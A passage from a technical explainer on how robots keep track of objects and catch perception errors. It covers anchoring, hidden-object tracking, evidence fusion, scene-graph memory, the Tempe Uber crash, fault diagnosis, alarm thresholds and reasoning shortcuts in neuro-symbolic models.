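A trained classifier then decides whether the two are the same object. People supplied 5,400 labelled comparisons, many from deliberately difficult scenes, and the classifier was right on 96.4% of those held back for testing. The split was random, so comparisons from the same scene may have been in both the training and test sets, which would make the figure too high. Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues report that accuracy fell to 92.5% without colour and to 72.8% without position.

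A system also has to match all the objects at once. Suppose cup-1 was at 0 cm along the table and cup-2 at 30 cm, and the new frame shows two identical cups at 20 cm and 50 cm. If the program matches the closest pair first, it matches cup-2 to the cup at 20 cm. That leaves cup-1 with the cup at 50 cm, for a total movement of 60 cm. Matching the cups in their original order gives a total of 40 cm, and is right if someone pushed both cups 20 cm. Liang and colleagues avoid this error by using an algorithm that minimises the total mismatch.

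### Keeping track of hidden objects

Because position matters so much, matching often fails when something moves an object while it is hidden. In one demonstration by Persson and colleagues, a hand covered an apple, moved it and uncovered it. On its own, the anchoring system lost the anchor apple-1 and created a new one, apple-3, for the same apple.

The researchers fixed this by connecting the anchoring system to a probabilistic logic reasoner, which represents an object's position as a set of guesses. When the apple disappears near the hand, a handwritten rule attaches the guesses to the hand, and they move with it. The reasoner sends the average of the guesses back to the anchoring system, which looks for the apple there and correctly identifies it as apple-1 again. The combined system also tracked a small block hidden under one of three identical larger blocks while someone shuffled the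 larger blocks.

An average works only if there is one possible hiding place. If a ball could be under the left mug or the right one, its average position is between the mugs, where the ball cannot be. Zuidberg Dos Martires and colleagues therefore keep all the guesses and compare a reappearing object with the nearest one. They covered the camera, hid a ball under one of three objects, and then shuffled the objects in view. The system kept guesses at each possible hiding place and recognised the ball as ball-1 when it reappeared.

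They also replaced the handwritten rule with one learned from recorded scenes. The old rule counted a visible object as a possible hiding place only if it was within 0.3 (probably metres) of where the missing object was last seen. In their example of a learned rule, the probability that an object at distance D is a possible hiding place is

1/(1 + e^(16.9D − 0.8)).

This is 0.69 at a distance of zero, 0.29 at 0.1 and 0.01 at 0.3. The training data included only 13 cases of a visible object becoming hidden, so the exact curve is uncertain. Because the result is a readable rule, the researchers could extend it by hand with another rule that an object can be inside something that is itself hidden. The system then tracked a ball under a mug that was itself under a box. Both studies demonstrate the method in a few scenes and don't report success rates.

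Liang and colleagues' system infers from actions that one object is attached to another. If the robot inserts a plug into a case and picks up the case, the plug's anchor moves with the case, and the case's anchor moves with the gripper. They tested the system on 1,371 synthetic ten-second videos in which a small golden ball moves among other shapes. Sometimes a cone covers the ball and carries it away. The table shows the average overlap between the predicted and true boxes around the ball, as a percentage of their combined area. OPNet is a neural network trained on videos of this kind, and the simple heuristic follows whichever object is nearest to the ball's last known position.

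| State of the ball | Simple heuristic | OPNet | Liang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible | 88.00 | 88.98 | 88.67 |
| Behind another object | 59.68 | 80.19 | 82.15 |
| Inside another object | 55.67 | 77.07 | 80.79 |
| Carried inside another object | 51.92 | 56.04 | 68.25 |
| All frames | 75.70 | 82.35 | 84.66 |

The rules helped most when another object carried the ball, as expected. But the comparison favours the rule-based system, because it received the dataset's labels for when a cone covered something, while OPNet had to infer this from the boxes. A robot would have similar information about objects it moves itself, because it controls its own actions. For objects that people move, it would first need to recognise what the people did.

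When all the systems received perfect boxes, the rule-based system scored 96.31 overall and OPNet scored 87.09. Many of the rule-based system's remaining errors came from its assumption that objects don't move on their own. If the ball rolled while it was out of sight, the system predicted that it was still in the old place.

### Adding up evidence from repeated frames

Once the anchors are reliable, the system can combine scores for the same atom across frames, usually by adding their log-odds. A score of 0.6 has odds of 1.5 to 1 and log-odds of 0.405. Starting from a belief of 0.5, five independent scores of 0.6 give log-odds of 2.03, or a probability of 0.88.

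If the starting belief is not 0.5, the program has to subtract the starting belief's log-odds from each calibrated score's log-odds before adding them up, or it will count the starting belief once per frame. For an atom that is true only 20% of the time, a score of 0.6 is stronger evidence than it would be if the starting belief were 0.5, and five independent frames with that score bring the probability above 0.99.

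Video frames are rarely independent. If a shadow makes the image model give holding(cup) a probability of 0.6, and the next four frames contain the same shadow, those frames add no new evidence and the probability should stay at 0.6. A program that treated all five frames as independent would reach 0.88, and at 30 frames per second it would pass 0.99999 within a second. A cautious program adds a new score only after the camera, the object or the lighting has changed.

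The sum can also hide a conflict between frames, which is another reason to keep the raw scores in the log. Two frames at 0.95 followed by two at 0.05 give a belief of 0.5, the same as no evidence. Either the cup moved, so the older scores no longer apply, or some of the scores were badly wrong.

### Scene graphs as object memory

Recent systems usually store anchors in a *scene graph*, a network whose nodes are objects and whose links are relations such as "on". *Towards Spatio-Temporal World Scene Graph Generation from Monocular Videos* (2026) points out that graphs built separately for each frame lose an object's identity, location and past relations when the object leaves the view. It proposes the task of building a graph of all known objects at every moment, including those out of sight. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) describes a graph that gives each object a permanent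 reference, a rough position and a measure of how recent the information is.

A persistent graph also has to drop objects that are gone. *PBD-AG* (Bao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) updates the log-odds that an object exists, adding 1.0 for a sighting and subtracting 0.7 for a miss, which roughly halves the odds. A miss counts only if the camera should have seen the object. To check this, the system projects points from the object's stored bounding box into the image and confirms that at least two are in range with nothing in front of them. If a cereal box hides the cup, the belief that the cup exists doesn't change.

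The system removes an object from the current graph once it has at least three such misses and its probability of existence is 0.12 or less. Three misses are enough if that probability starts at 0.5. But if nothing limits the total, an object seen ten times would need 18 misses, so a familiar cup could stay in the graph long after someone took it. The system keeps the records of removed objects and restores their old identities if they reappear.

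Bao and colleagues tested the memory on three simulated sequences in a hotel suite, with 12 scheduled changes such as an object disappearing or moving to another surface.

| Version | Changes detected | Present objects reported absent | Identity switches per sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 11 of 12 | 1.4% | 0 |
| Without the visibility check | 6 of 12 | 26.2% | 0 |
| Without persistent identities | 6 of 12 | 1.4% | 43 |

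The strongest simpler methods detected 8 of the 12 changes, only three fewer than the full system. The effects of removing a component are much larger and more convincing. The evidence from physical robots consists of demonstrations without measurements.

The event record is the most useful part for auditing. Every time the system adds, confirms, moves or removes an object, or finds it on a different surface, it stores the object's identity, the frame and the details of the event. A person can then look up when the system recorded that cup-1 had left the table.

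### Checking the memory with rules

Systems differ in whether they update the stored state before or after the sensors confirm an action's effects. As described earlier, Oloo and colleagues update the graph with the expected effects and then check them against a new image. They also check an action's preconditions before it starts. *ANCHOR* (2026) uses expected effects only as predictions for the planner and changes the stored state only when the sensors confirm them, so it can't record a grasp that never happened. However, the gripper often blocks the view of the object it holds, so the robot needs other evidence, such as the current in the gripper's motors.

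These checks compare one action with one result. Temporal consistency rules apply to every pair of frames, whether or not the robot acts:

- An object keeps its class.
- An object moves no faster than is physically plausible. If cup-1 moves a metre between frames a thirtieth of a second apart, its speed would be 30 metres per second, and the anchor has probably passed to another cup.
- An object in plain view doesn't vanish at the same moment as a new one appears in its place.
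- A relation doesn't flip back and forth within a fraction of a second. *GraSP-VLA* (2025) filters out relations that change from "above" to "below" and back this quickly.

Filtering out the flips gives the planner a steadier graph, but they also suggest that the image model is performing poorly, so the system should log them before deleting them.

The class rule works only if matching doesn't depend on class. Bao and colleagues require a new detection of a small object to have the same class as the anchor it matches. If the detector labels a mug as a bowl for a few frames, the system can't match those detections to the mug and may start a new record. Each record then has a single class, so neither violates the class rule, though the change would still violate the rule about vanishing and appearing objects.

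### The Tempe crash

A system that discarded an object's history whenever its label changed contributed to a death. In the March 2018 crash mentioned earlier, an Uber test vehicle was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit a woman pushing a bicycle. The US National Transportation Safety Board, or NTSB, reconstructed the vehicle's perception from its recorded data:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
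|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Static |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between static and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

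The sensors detected her in time, and she was walking across the road throughout. But whenever the software changed her label, it ignored her earlier positions when predicting her path. It treated an "other" object as standing still and assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would follow the lane. Before its last prediction, the software never predicted that she would cross in front of the car.

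The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and even the correct label might not have been enough. It did not assign the goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from a crossing. It could use a pedestrian's speed and direction to predict such a path, but only after continuously detecting the person as a pedestrian. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* states that the design did not consider jaywalking. The designers had in effect built into the software's predictions the assumption that pedestrians would follow the rules about where to cross.

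The rule that an object keeps its class would have flagged the first change of label, 5.2 seconds before impact, if the system had recognised that both labels belonged to one object. But the software treated each relabelled object as new, so the rule about one object vanishing as another appears would have been more reliable. Even a flag at the next change, 4.2 seconds before impact, would have left time to act, since the NTSB found that full braking about two seconds before impact could still have stopped the car before it reached the pedestrian.

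But a flag would have shown only that the labels were unreliable, not where the object was going. A bush that the software briefly labelled a vehicle could raise the same flag, and braking hard for every such case would be dangerous too. To choose a safe action, the car also needed to predict her path from her past positions, which didn't require the right label, and to have a policy for braking when the label was in doubt.

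The braking policy was also a problem. When the software recognised the emergency, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held back braking for one second because Uber was worried about false alarms. The design also ruled out maximum braking if it could only soften a crash, not prevent it. Braking earlier would have avoided these limits. At 3.9 seconds before impact, the car was 243 feet (74 metres) away, and a steady deceleration of about 2.7 m/s², well below the system's limit of 7 m/s², would have stopped it in time. In addition, the human operator was streaming a television show on a phone, and Uber had switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car.

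Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere, and to brake without the delay. When the company ran the recorded sensor data through the new version, the software identified the pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than 4 seconds before it. The new version also labelled her correctly, so the simulation doesn't show how much the retained history would have helped if the labels had kept changing.

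## Finding the faulty observation and deciding what to do

When the scores for holding(cup) and on(cup, table) break the rule that links them, the robot has to work out which score is wrong and whether to act on it. Logic can narrow the search to a few atoms, but choosing among them requires probabilities and often a second sensor.

### Conflicts and repairs

A *minimal conflict* is a set of recorded atoms that can't all be right, but would be consistent if any one were removed. For the cup, it is the pair holding(cup) and on(cup, table). The record may contain many other atoms, but they aren't part of this conflict.

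If the rules only forbid pairs, a program can look up each pair, but conflicts among three or more atoms need a search. Suppose the robot has recorded four atoms: the cup is in the box, the box is in the cupboard, the cup is on the table and the plate is blue. Under the rules, anything in a box is wherever the box is, and nothing is both in the cupboard and on the table. The program removes one atom at a time and checks whether the rest still break the rules. They still do without the plate's colour, so the program leaves that atom out. Removing any one of the other three resolves the conflict, so the program puts each of those back. The three atoms that remain are a minimal conflict, and finding it took one check per atom.

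If the record contains several conflicts, the order of removal determines which one the program finds, and that one may not be the smallest. To be sure of finding the smallest, the program can test every pair, then every set of three, and so on, but this soon becomes slow.

A *repair* changes enough atoms to resolve every conflict. Suppose the image model also reports that the gripper is empty, which conflicts with holding(cup). Recording holding(cup) as false resolves both conflicts. Another repair keeps holding(cup) and rejects the other two atoms. Any repair must change at least one atom from every minimal conflict. Raymond Reiter based a theory of diagnosing faulty equipment on this idea in 1987.

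The program uses the scores to choose the repair with the smallest penalty. Reversing an atom with score p has a penalty of ln(p/(1 − p)) if the robot recorded it as true, and ln((1 − p)/p) if the robot recorded it as false. The penalty is ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, for dropping holding(cup) and ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85, for dropping on(cup, table), so the program drops holding(cup) and records that the cup is on the table.

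With these costs, the lowest-cost repair always gives the most probable state that the rules allow, if the atoms are otherwise independent. But that state can still be more likely wrong than right. In the belief calculated earlier, "only on the table" had a probability of 0.48. A robot that repaired its record and deleted the scores would treat that guess as a fact.

Changing as few atoms as possible can give a worse repair. Suppose the scores are 0.95 for holding(cup), 0.7 for on(cup, table) and 0.6 for "gripper empty". Dropping holding(cup) changes only one atom but has a penalty of 2.94. Dropping the other two is better because their penalties, 0.847 and 0.405, total only about 1.25.

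These penalties also make the repair sensitive to overconfidence, because they grow without limit as a score approaches 1. Reversing a score of 0.99 carries a penalty of 4.6, more than reversing five scores of 0.7 combined. Giunchiglia and colleagues corrected road labels with a method that multiplies each score by a measure of reliability, so no single label can carry a penalty above 1. That is safer when the scores are badly calibrated, but the repair with the lowest total penalty is no longer guaranteed to be the most probable state.

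### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the gripper has a sensor that measures how far its fingers have closed. It reads "empty" 90% of the time when the hand is empty and 10% of the time when the hand is holding the cup, so an "empty" reading is nine times more likely when the hand is empty. The camera's score of 0.6 gives odds of 1.5 to 1 that the robot is holding the cup. An "empty" reading divides those odds by nine, which gives 1 to 6, or a probability of 0.14. The table shows how this reading and the opposite one would change the belief.

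| | Camera only | Sensor reads "empty" | Sensor reads "holding" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of holding(cup) before the rule | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.93 |
| Conflict mass | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Belief: on the table | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.14 |
| Belief: in the gripper | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| Belief: neither | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

If the reading is "empty", the conflict almost disappears, which suggests that the camera's score for holding(cup) was faulty. If the reading is "holding", the conflict mass rises to 0.65 because the score of 0.7 for on(cup, table) now contradicts two sources instead of one. The robot is nevertheless more certain where the cup is, so an alarm based only on conflict mass would go off just when the robot had found the likely error.

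The calculation assumes that the hand holds either the cup or nothing. It also assumes that the two sensors make mistakes independently, which is plausible here because a shadow doesn't affect the fingers. The same shadow could mislead a second VLM looking at the same image, so its report should not be given the same factor of nine.

### Finding a faulty source

An atom can be wrong because of a single bad frame or because the software that produced it is unreliable. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) distinguishes between faulty outputs and faulty modules. Finding a faulty output helps prevent an accident while the robot is running, but finding a faulty module is usually more informative for designers and regulators.

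*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2020) describes how to find faulty modules by comparing their outputs. If two modules disagree, at least one of them is faulty, so the program looks for the smallest set of modules that includes at least one from every disagreement. Suppose the finger sensor and a force sensor in the wrist both indicate an empty hand, while the image model reports a cup. One fault in the image model explains both disagreements, whereas blaming the other sensors requires two faults. Without the force sensor, the program could not tell whether the finger sensor or the image model was faulty.

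A system needs at least 2t + 1 modules, each tested by at least t others, to guarantee that it can identify up to t faulty ones. For example, a ring of five modules, each tested by only one neighbour, is enough to identify one fault but not two. Two different pairs of faulty modules can produce the same test results, because a faulty module may wrongly report that a good one is faulty.

The guarantee treats all modules as equally reliable. If the designer knows how often each sensor is wrong, probabilities can settle a disagreement between only two modules, as the finger sensor did. Another approach is to test the steps inside one pipeline. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) runs reliability tests on intermediate outputs and uses a causal model to relate the results to possible faults and to conditions around the robot.

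A program can also disregard a source for one kind of object. *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models* (Leiva, Ngu and colleagues, 2025) combines several detectors that label simulated aerial images in unfamiliar weather. Its program might accept one detector's vehicle labels but reject its pedestrian labels. It keeps as many labels as possible while holding the rate of contradictions, such as an object labelled both "vehicle" and "pedestrian", below a set limit. Over 15 test sets, its F1 score averaged about 13.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best single detector's.

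Much of this gain may come from having several detectors rather than from the logic. In a follow-up study, *Adversarially Robust Abductive Fusion of Pre-trained Transformer-based Perception Models*, Leiva, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that the best form of majority voting had an F1 score within 0.005 of the logic-based method's on normal data.

### Choosing a response

Some conflicts only need to be logged. For example, if the robot is about to wipe the far end of the counter, it doesn't matter yet where the cup is. A useful test is whether the robot's next action would differ between the likely states. If it would, there are five main options.

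| Response | When it fits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Look again | Something blocks the view, or the object is small or far away | The image model may repeat its mistake |
| Use another sensor | A sensor with different weaknesses can measure the same thing | Few predicates have such a sensor |
| Plan for both possibilities | One plan works in every likely state, and its extra steps do no harm | Planning is slower, and such a plan may not exist |
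| Stop | The next action could cause damage, and standing still is safe | The robot loses time, and some robots can't stop safely |
| Ask a person | A mistake would be costly, or the rule itself may be wrong | Someone has to be available and able to judge |

The best response can change as evidence arrives. After the finger sensor reads "empty", the robot is about 95% sure that it isn't holding the cup. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether the cup is on the table or somewhere else. The gripper can't determine which, so the robot should look again.

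### Looking again

The system that Oloo and colleagues published in April 2026 runs checks before and after each action. For each check, it asks a VLM five of the differently worded questions described earlier and takes the majority answer. If the robot needs a better view, the VLM suggests a direction such as "left", "above" or "closer", and the robot moves that way and repeats the questions.

The five answers are weaker evidence than five separate observations. If each answer had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, the majority would be wrong only about 6% of the time. But if a shadow causes the mistake, all five answers will probably be wrong, and the majority will still be wrong 20% of the time. Changing the wording mainly exposes errors that depend on the wording, so a new viewpoint is useful because it can also expose errors that depend on the image.

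The robot can try only a limited number of viewpoints. When it reaches the limit, it accepts the latest majority answer, even if the five answers still differ. The planner then receives an uncertain answer as fact. It would be safer for the robot to report the uncertainty to the planner, or to stop and ask someone.

The real-robot test mentioned earlier consisted of 25 trials each of collecting a cup, cutting a lemon, storing firewood and fetching a plate. Something unexpected happened in 72 of the 100 trials, such as a failed grasp or someone moving an object. The tested system succeeded in 88% of trials, compared with 76% for OK-Robot, which handles unexpected situations but doesn't seek better views. It also outperformed COWP, which plans tasks but not the robot's motions. If each method had 100 trials, the true advantage over OK-Robot could be from about 1 to 23 percentage points. The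 remaining failures were mostly mechanical, such as gripper slips.

In a simulated test, the robot completed 66.5% of tasks when it checked both the conditions before an action and the effects afterwards, 53% when it checked only the effects, and about 41% when it checked only the conditions. The researchers had made half of all grasps and cuts fail, and only a check afterwards can catch such failures directly. Checks beforehand would probably matter more in a kitchen where people often move things.

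### Planning for both possibilities

Azran and colleagues call their household planner RoVLaP, short for Robust Vision-Language Planning. It looks for one plan that works from all of the most likely states, and it makes a new plan in three situations:

- *Improbable plan*: new images have made the states that the plan covers too unlikely, so their combined probability falls below the chosen threshold.
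- *Unsafe action*: the conditions for the next action don't hold in every state that the plan covers.
- *Plan exhaustion*: the robot has finished the plan, but the goal is still not probable enough.

RoVLaP combines evidence across images, so one odd answer from the VLM usually isn't enough to trigger a new plan. A simpler planner would replan whenever an image didn't match the expected state. Because a VLM's answers can change sharply from one image to the next, the robot would then replan constantly.

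The researchers tested RoVLaP in a simulated household against two other ways of using the same VLM, GPT-4.1. In one, the VLM writes the plan itself, and in the other, a classical planner treats the VLM's answers as facts. The table gives the share of tasks completed. Harder tasks need more actions.

| Difficulty | VLM writes the plan | VLM's answers treated as facts | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 20.0% | 40.0% | 86.7% |
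| Medium | 7.1% | 21.4% | 57.1% |
| Hard | 33.3% | 0.0% | 66.7% |

Azran and colleagues don't state the number of trials. The smallest numbers that fit all the percentages are 15 simple, 14 medium and 9 hard trials per method, or 38 in total. In that case, RoVLaP succeeded in 27 trials and the other methods in 7 and 9. The overall advantage is too large to be chance, but the figures for each difficulty are very uncertain. Six successes in nine trials are compatible with a true success rate from 30% to 93%.

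RoVLaP's better first plans explain only part of its advantage. On simple tasks, its first plan was valid 66.7% of the time, compared with 40% when the planner treated the VLM's answers as facts. The two methods tied at 50% on medium tasks and 22.2% on hard ones, so RoVLaP's advantage there must have come from combining new evidence and replanning after the first plan. It also called the planner less often, 1.9 times per hard task compared with 10.3.

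The researchers left out several types of task because the planning software sometimes never returned an answer. They did this without regard to which method did better, so the comparison is still fair. But a robot whose planner hangs has failed its task, so the reported success rates are probably higher than they would be for household tasks in general.

Planning for several states also works best when unnecessary actions are harmless. In the example with the misread book, the robot first tries to place a book that it may not be holding. The simulation allows this, and the action has no effect if the hand is empty. Opening an empty gripper over a shelf is harmless on a real robot too. But tipping a jug that may be full could spill it, so a robot unsure about the jug should look again first.

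Azran and colleagues prove that the plan covers the true state if the errors in all the atoms' probabilities add up to less than the threshold. With 20 atoms and a threshold of 0.9, the average error must be below 0.045, so the guarantee requires very accurate probabilities even in a small scene.

When the record changes, the robot may be able to keep most of its old plan. *From Perception to Symbolic Task Planning* (Chen and Deng, 2026) describes robots that build a timber wall alongside people. If someone installs a stud out of order, the planner cancels that task and reassigns only what it has to. In simulation, no robot lost a task that it could still do. But the system treats any change that its robots didn't cause as a person's action. It can therefore mistake a misread image for a worker installing a stud, and the robots may leave a gap in the wall.

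### Alarms, stopping and asking

Every check sometimes flags a frame with nothing wrong. If this happens in 1% of frames and the robot checks ten frames a second, it raises six false alarms a minute. A robot that stopped each time would get little done, and a person who had to answer each alarm would soon start ignoring them. To average one false alarm an hour, the check could wrongly flag only 1 in 36,000 frames.

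When real errors are rare, most alarms can be false. Suppose 1 frame in 1,000 contains a real error, and the check catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the correct frames. In 100,000 frames, it would raise 90 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about one alarm in twelve would be real.

Waiting for several flagged frames in a row reduces false alarms. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, three in a row would occur about once every 28 hours, and waiting for the third frame would delay a true alarm by only a fifth of a second. But a lasting shadow can cause a false alarm in all three frames, so the real improvement would be smaller.

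The right threshold depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If a needless stop wastes 10 seconds and a broken cup takes 10 minutes to clean up, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of breaking the cup is above 1 in 60. For a knife near a person, the robot should stop at a much lower probability. A single threshold for every rule would make the robot stop too often for cups or too rarely for knives. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they delayed emergency braking by a second to avoid reacting to false alarms.

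In *From Theory to Practice*, Jain, Long and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network on 40 successful runs of a pick-and-place task to learn what the sensor readings should look like at each step. They used another 20 runs to set a threshold for how far readings can differ from the learned pattern. If the readings exceed that threshold, the robot stops and alerts an operator, who can see which step failed on a diagram of the task. Because 20 runs is a small sample, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 15% of runs even if none of the 20 crossed the threshold.

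### When the robot breaks a safety rule

When a safety rule is broken, the robot should change its behavior rather than repair its record. *Ontology-Guided Multi-Modal Perception for Trusted and Explainable Robotic Action* (De Gasperis, Facchini and Rehman, February 2026) presents a navigation system that checks such rules in SHACL.

A neural network divides each camera image into regions, such as walls, pedestrians and restricted zones. The system uses an ontology of 31 classes to turn these regions into statements, such as "robot-1 is inside zone-3". It then applies 14 SHACL rule shapes. Five concern positions, such as entering a restricted zone, and four concern movement, such as turning too sharply. The other five derive further relations, such as "near". Each check takes 10 milliseconds or less on average, compared with up to 200 milliseconds for analysing the image and about a second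 for planning a route.

The system also makes the route planner avoid restricted zones by penalizing routes that pass close to them. The table compares this modified planner with the ordinary one.

| | Ordinary planner | With the added cost |
|---|---|---|
| Violation rate | 11.8% | 11.8% |
| Smallest clearance | 4.2 pixels | 4.8 pixels |
| Average clearance | 6.7 pixels | 7.1 pixels |
| Planning time | 1,050 ms | 1,080 ms |

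The robot kept slightly farther from the zones but broke the rules just as often. De Gasperis and colleagues explain that they evaluated both planners on identical sets of trajectories, and that small changes in distance don't affect the violations. If so, the test couldn't have shown fewer violations, and it provides no evidence that the checks make the robot safer. The change in distance is also hard to interpret because it is measured in pixels, and the real distance a pixel represents can vary with the camera's view.

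The paper describes its segmentation network and dataset inconsistently. In the methods section, the network is a modified SegFormer, but in the experiments section it is DeepLabV3 with a ResNet-50 encoder. The paper also describes the dataset as indoor and semi-outdoor in one place and as outdoor road scenes in another. Someone trying to reproduce the results would have to check the published code.

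For each violation, the system reports the smallest change that would satisfy the rule. In the paper's example, a robot has entered a restricted zone at 1.28 metres per second, and the advice is to slow to 0.5. That would satisfy the speed rule but leave the robot in a zone it isn't allowed to enter. The formal definition is even riskier, because it defines the change as the smallest set of statements to remove from the record. Deleting "robot-1 is inside zone-3" satisfies the rule without moving the robot. The search should therefore consider only changes the robot can make by acting, such as leaving the zone.

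### Errors that agree

A rule check can only find errors that produce a contradiction. Suppose the cup is on the shelf, but the image model gives on(cup, table) a score of 0.95 and holding(cup) a score of 0.02. The conflict mass is only 0.019, so the check doesn't flag the frame. None of the scores looks uncertain either, and the robot reaches for a cup that isn't there. The Franka robot's sponge was a similar case, since the VLM's two wrong answers were consistent with each other.

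The timber-wall study may show the same limit on a larger scale. Chen and Deng gave three VLMs images of partly built walls and had them identify the missing parts. A checking stage then applied ordered rules, for example that a horizontal part needs studs to support it. It also used a second VLM prompt to filter out background objects. The table shows the percentage of correct results before and after this stage, with 100 images for each kind of scene.

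| Scene | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoors, uncluttered | 95 → 95 | 82 → 82 | 71 → 71 |
| Indoors, cluttered | 89 → 98 | 74 → 83 | 40 → 85 |
| Outdoors, uncluttered | 83 → 83 | 48 → 48 | 34 → 34 |
| Indoors, cluttered, different wall | 74 → 81 | 80 → 85 | 55 → 64 |

Checking helped in every cluttered scene, where people and tools caused errors such as a stud standing on its own. It made no difference in the uncluttered scenes, even when two thirds of the results were wrong. The errors left in those scenes may have described walls that someone could have built, which would break no rule. The filter also had little to remove there, which would partly explain the difference between the two kinds of scene.

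Adding more image models doesn't solve the problem if they make the same mistakes. In their 2026 study, Leiva and colleagues simulated an attack that made a minority of six detectors agree on a wrong label. A minority can win a vote if the other detectors disagree with one another or detect nothing. When the attack flipped 90% of the labels it targeted, the consistency-based method had an average F1 score of 0.42, compared with 0.35 for voting, so both methods still made many mistakes. The researchers had also used the correct answers to remove every detection that matched no real object, which a working robot couldn't do.

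Shared weaknesses make faults harder to identify because one problem can mislead several sources at once. If one shadow misleads three image models, the system has three faults, and according to the formula of Antonante and colleagues, it needs at least seven sources to be sure of identifying them. A finger sensor, which the shadow doesn't affect, is a better addition than a fourth image model.

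## Testing whether a predicate means what its name says

A network that learns its predicates through the rules, as NEUPRO does, can make systematic mistakes that break no rule, because training rewards any scores that lead to the right conclusion under the rules.

Suppose a car must stop if the light is red or a pedestrian is on the road, and people label each training photograph only "stop" or "go". A network that has learned the reasoning shortcut of reporting a red light whenever it sees a pedestrian still gets every label right. The car behaves correctly, but when it stops for a pedestrian, it logs a red light as the reason.

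### The formal definition

Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey from July 2026, define shortcuts by comparing the true concepts in a scene with the ones the network predicts. Let g stand for the true values, such as "no red light, one pedestrian". The network f takes an image x and returns probabilities for the possible combinations of concepts. Averaging its output over all images with the same true values gives

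α(g) = average of f(x) over the images x whose true concepts are g.

The mapping α therefore describes how the network reads each true situation. For a perfect network, α(g) = g. Let β be the step that applies the rules to the predicted concepts, and β* the correct step from true concepts to answers. Then α is a reasoning shortcut if:

- α(g) differs from g for at least one g
- some network that the designer's method could learn produces α
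- β(α(g)) = β*(g) for every g that occurs in the training data.

The first condition covers all situations, while the last covers only those in the training data. So a network that interprets every training situation correctly but misinterprets a combination absent from that data also counts as having a shortcut.

### Counting the shortcuts

The red light and the pedestrian can each be present or absent, which gives four true situations. If the network gives one definite reading for each situation, there are 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 possible mappings. When neither is present, the right answer is "go", and only the reading "neither" produces it. The other three situations require "stop", which follows from any of three readings: red light only, pedestrian only, or both. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 mappings give every correct answer, and 26 of them are shortcuts. The table shows the intended mapping and two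 of the shortcuts.

| True situation | Intended reading | Pedestrians read as red lights | Names swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Red light only | Red light | Red light | Pedestrian |
| Pedestrian only | Pedestrian | Red light | Red light |
| Both | Both | Red light | Both |

If people label both concepts in the "red light only" case, the mapping for that case is fixed and 3 × 3 = 9 mappings remain. Predicting each concept from its own true value alone rules out more mappings. The red-light score then can't depend on pedestrians, nor the pedestrian score on the light. When there is only a red light, only the red-light predictor can produce "stop", so it has to be right. The same argument applies when there is only a pedestrian, which leaves only the intended mapping.

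That result depends on the training data. If pedestrians appeared only at red lights, the red light would always explain the stop. A pedestrian predictor that always output "no" would then fit every label, so two mappings would remain.

The number of mappings grows quickly with more concepts. If M combinations of concepts share an answer, they multiply the number by M^M. Adding a green light gives eight situations. If the car may go in only one of them, the other seven contribute 7^7, or 823,543, mappings.

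A rule check passes all 27 mappings because it compares the predicted concepts only with the answer, not with the true situation, and in every case the concepts and the answer fit the rule. No rule forbids a red light without a pedestrian, so the conflict mass can also be zero. Adding a rule can help. If the knowledge base includes the rule that a light can't be red and green at once, a network that classifies pedestrians as red lights will break it when someone crosses in front of a green light, provided the network also recognises the green light.

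### When shortcuts can be ruled out

A theorem by Marconato and colleagues has four conditions. The concepts must contain everything needed to work out the answer. Each image must show its concepts unambiguously. Each combination of concepts must have exactly one right answer. The fourth condition, *extremality*, concerns the step that applies the rules. If the network splits its probability between two combinations with different answers, the result must be less certain than the more certain of the results those combinations would give alone. Probabilistic logic systems such as DeepProbLog meet this condition.

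If all four conditions hold and the count of definite shortcuts is zero, any network that fits the labels as well as possible has learned the intended concepts. A kitchen robot will often not meet the second condition, because a cereal box can hide the cup. The theorem also assumes unlimited data and perfect training.

One result for finite data applies to networks that read each of k objects separately and in the same way, provided the rule meets a further condition. As the error on final answers approaches zero, the error on concepts is at most proportional to the k-th root of the answer error. With two objects, a 1% answer error is compatible with a concept error of around 10%, give or take a constant factor. So even on a task without shortcuts, a network's concepts can be less accurate than its final answers suggest.

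A designer can estimate the count before training. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) provides a tool called countrss, which turns the conditions into a logical formula and counts its solutions. For a rule that requires three concepts to be true together, the tool found 6 mappings that fit a complete training set. These are the six ways of ordering the three concepts, so the intended mapping is one of them. With a single training example, the number rose to 48 or 336, depending on the example's label. The tool assumes that the network processes the concepts separately, so it can miss shortcuts in a network that doesn't. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) addresses the simpler question of whether a set of rules allows any shortcut at all.

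### Results on driving data

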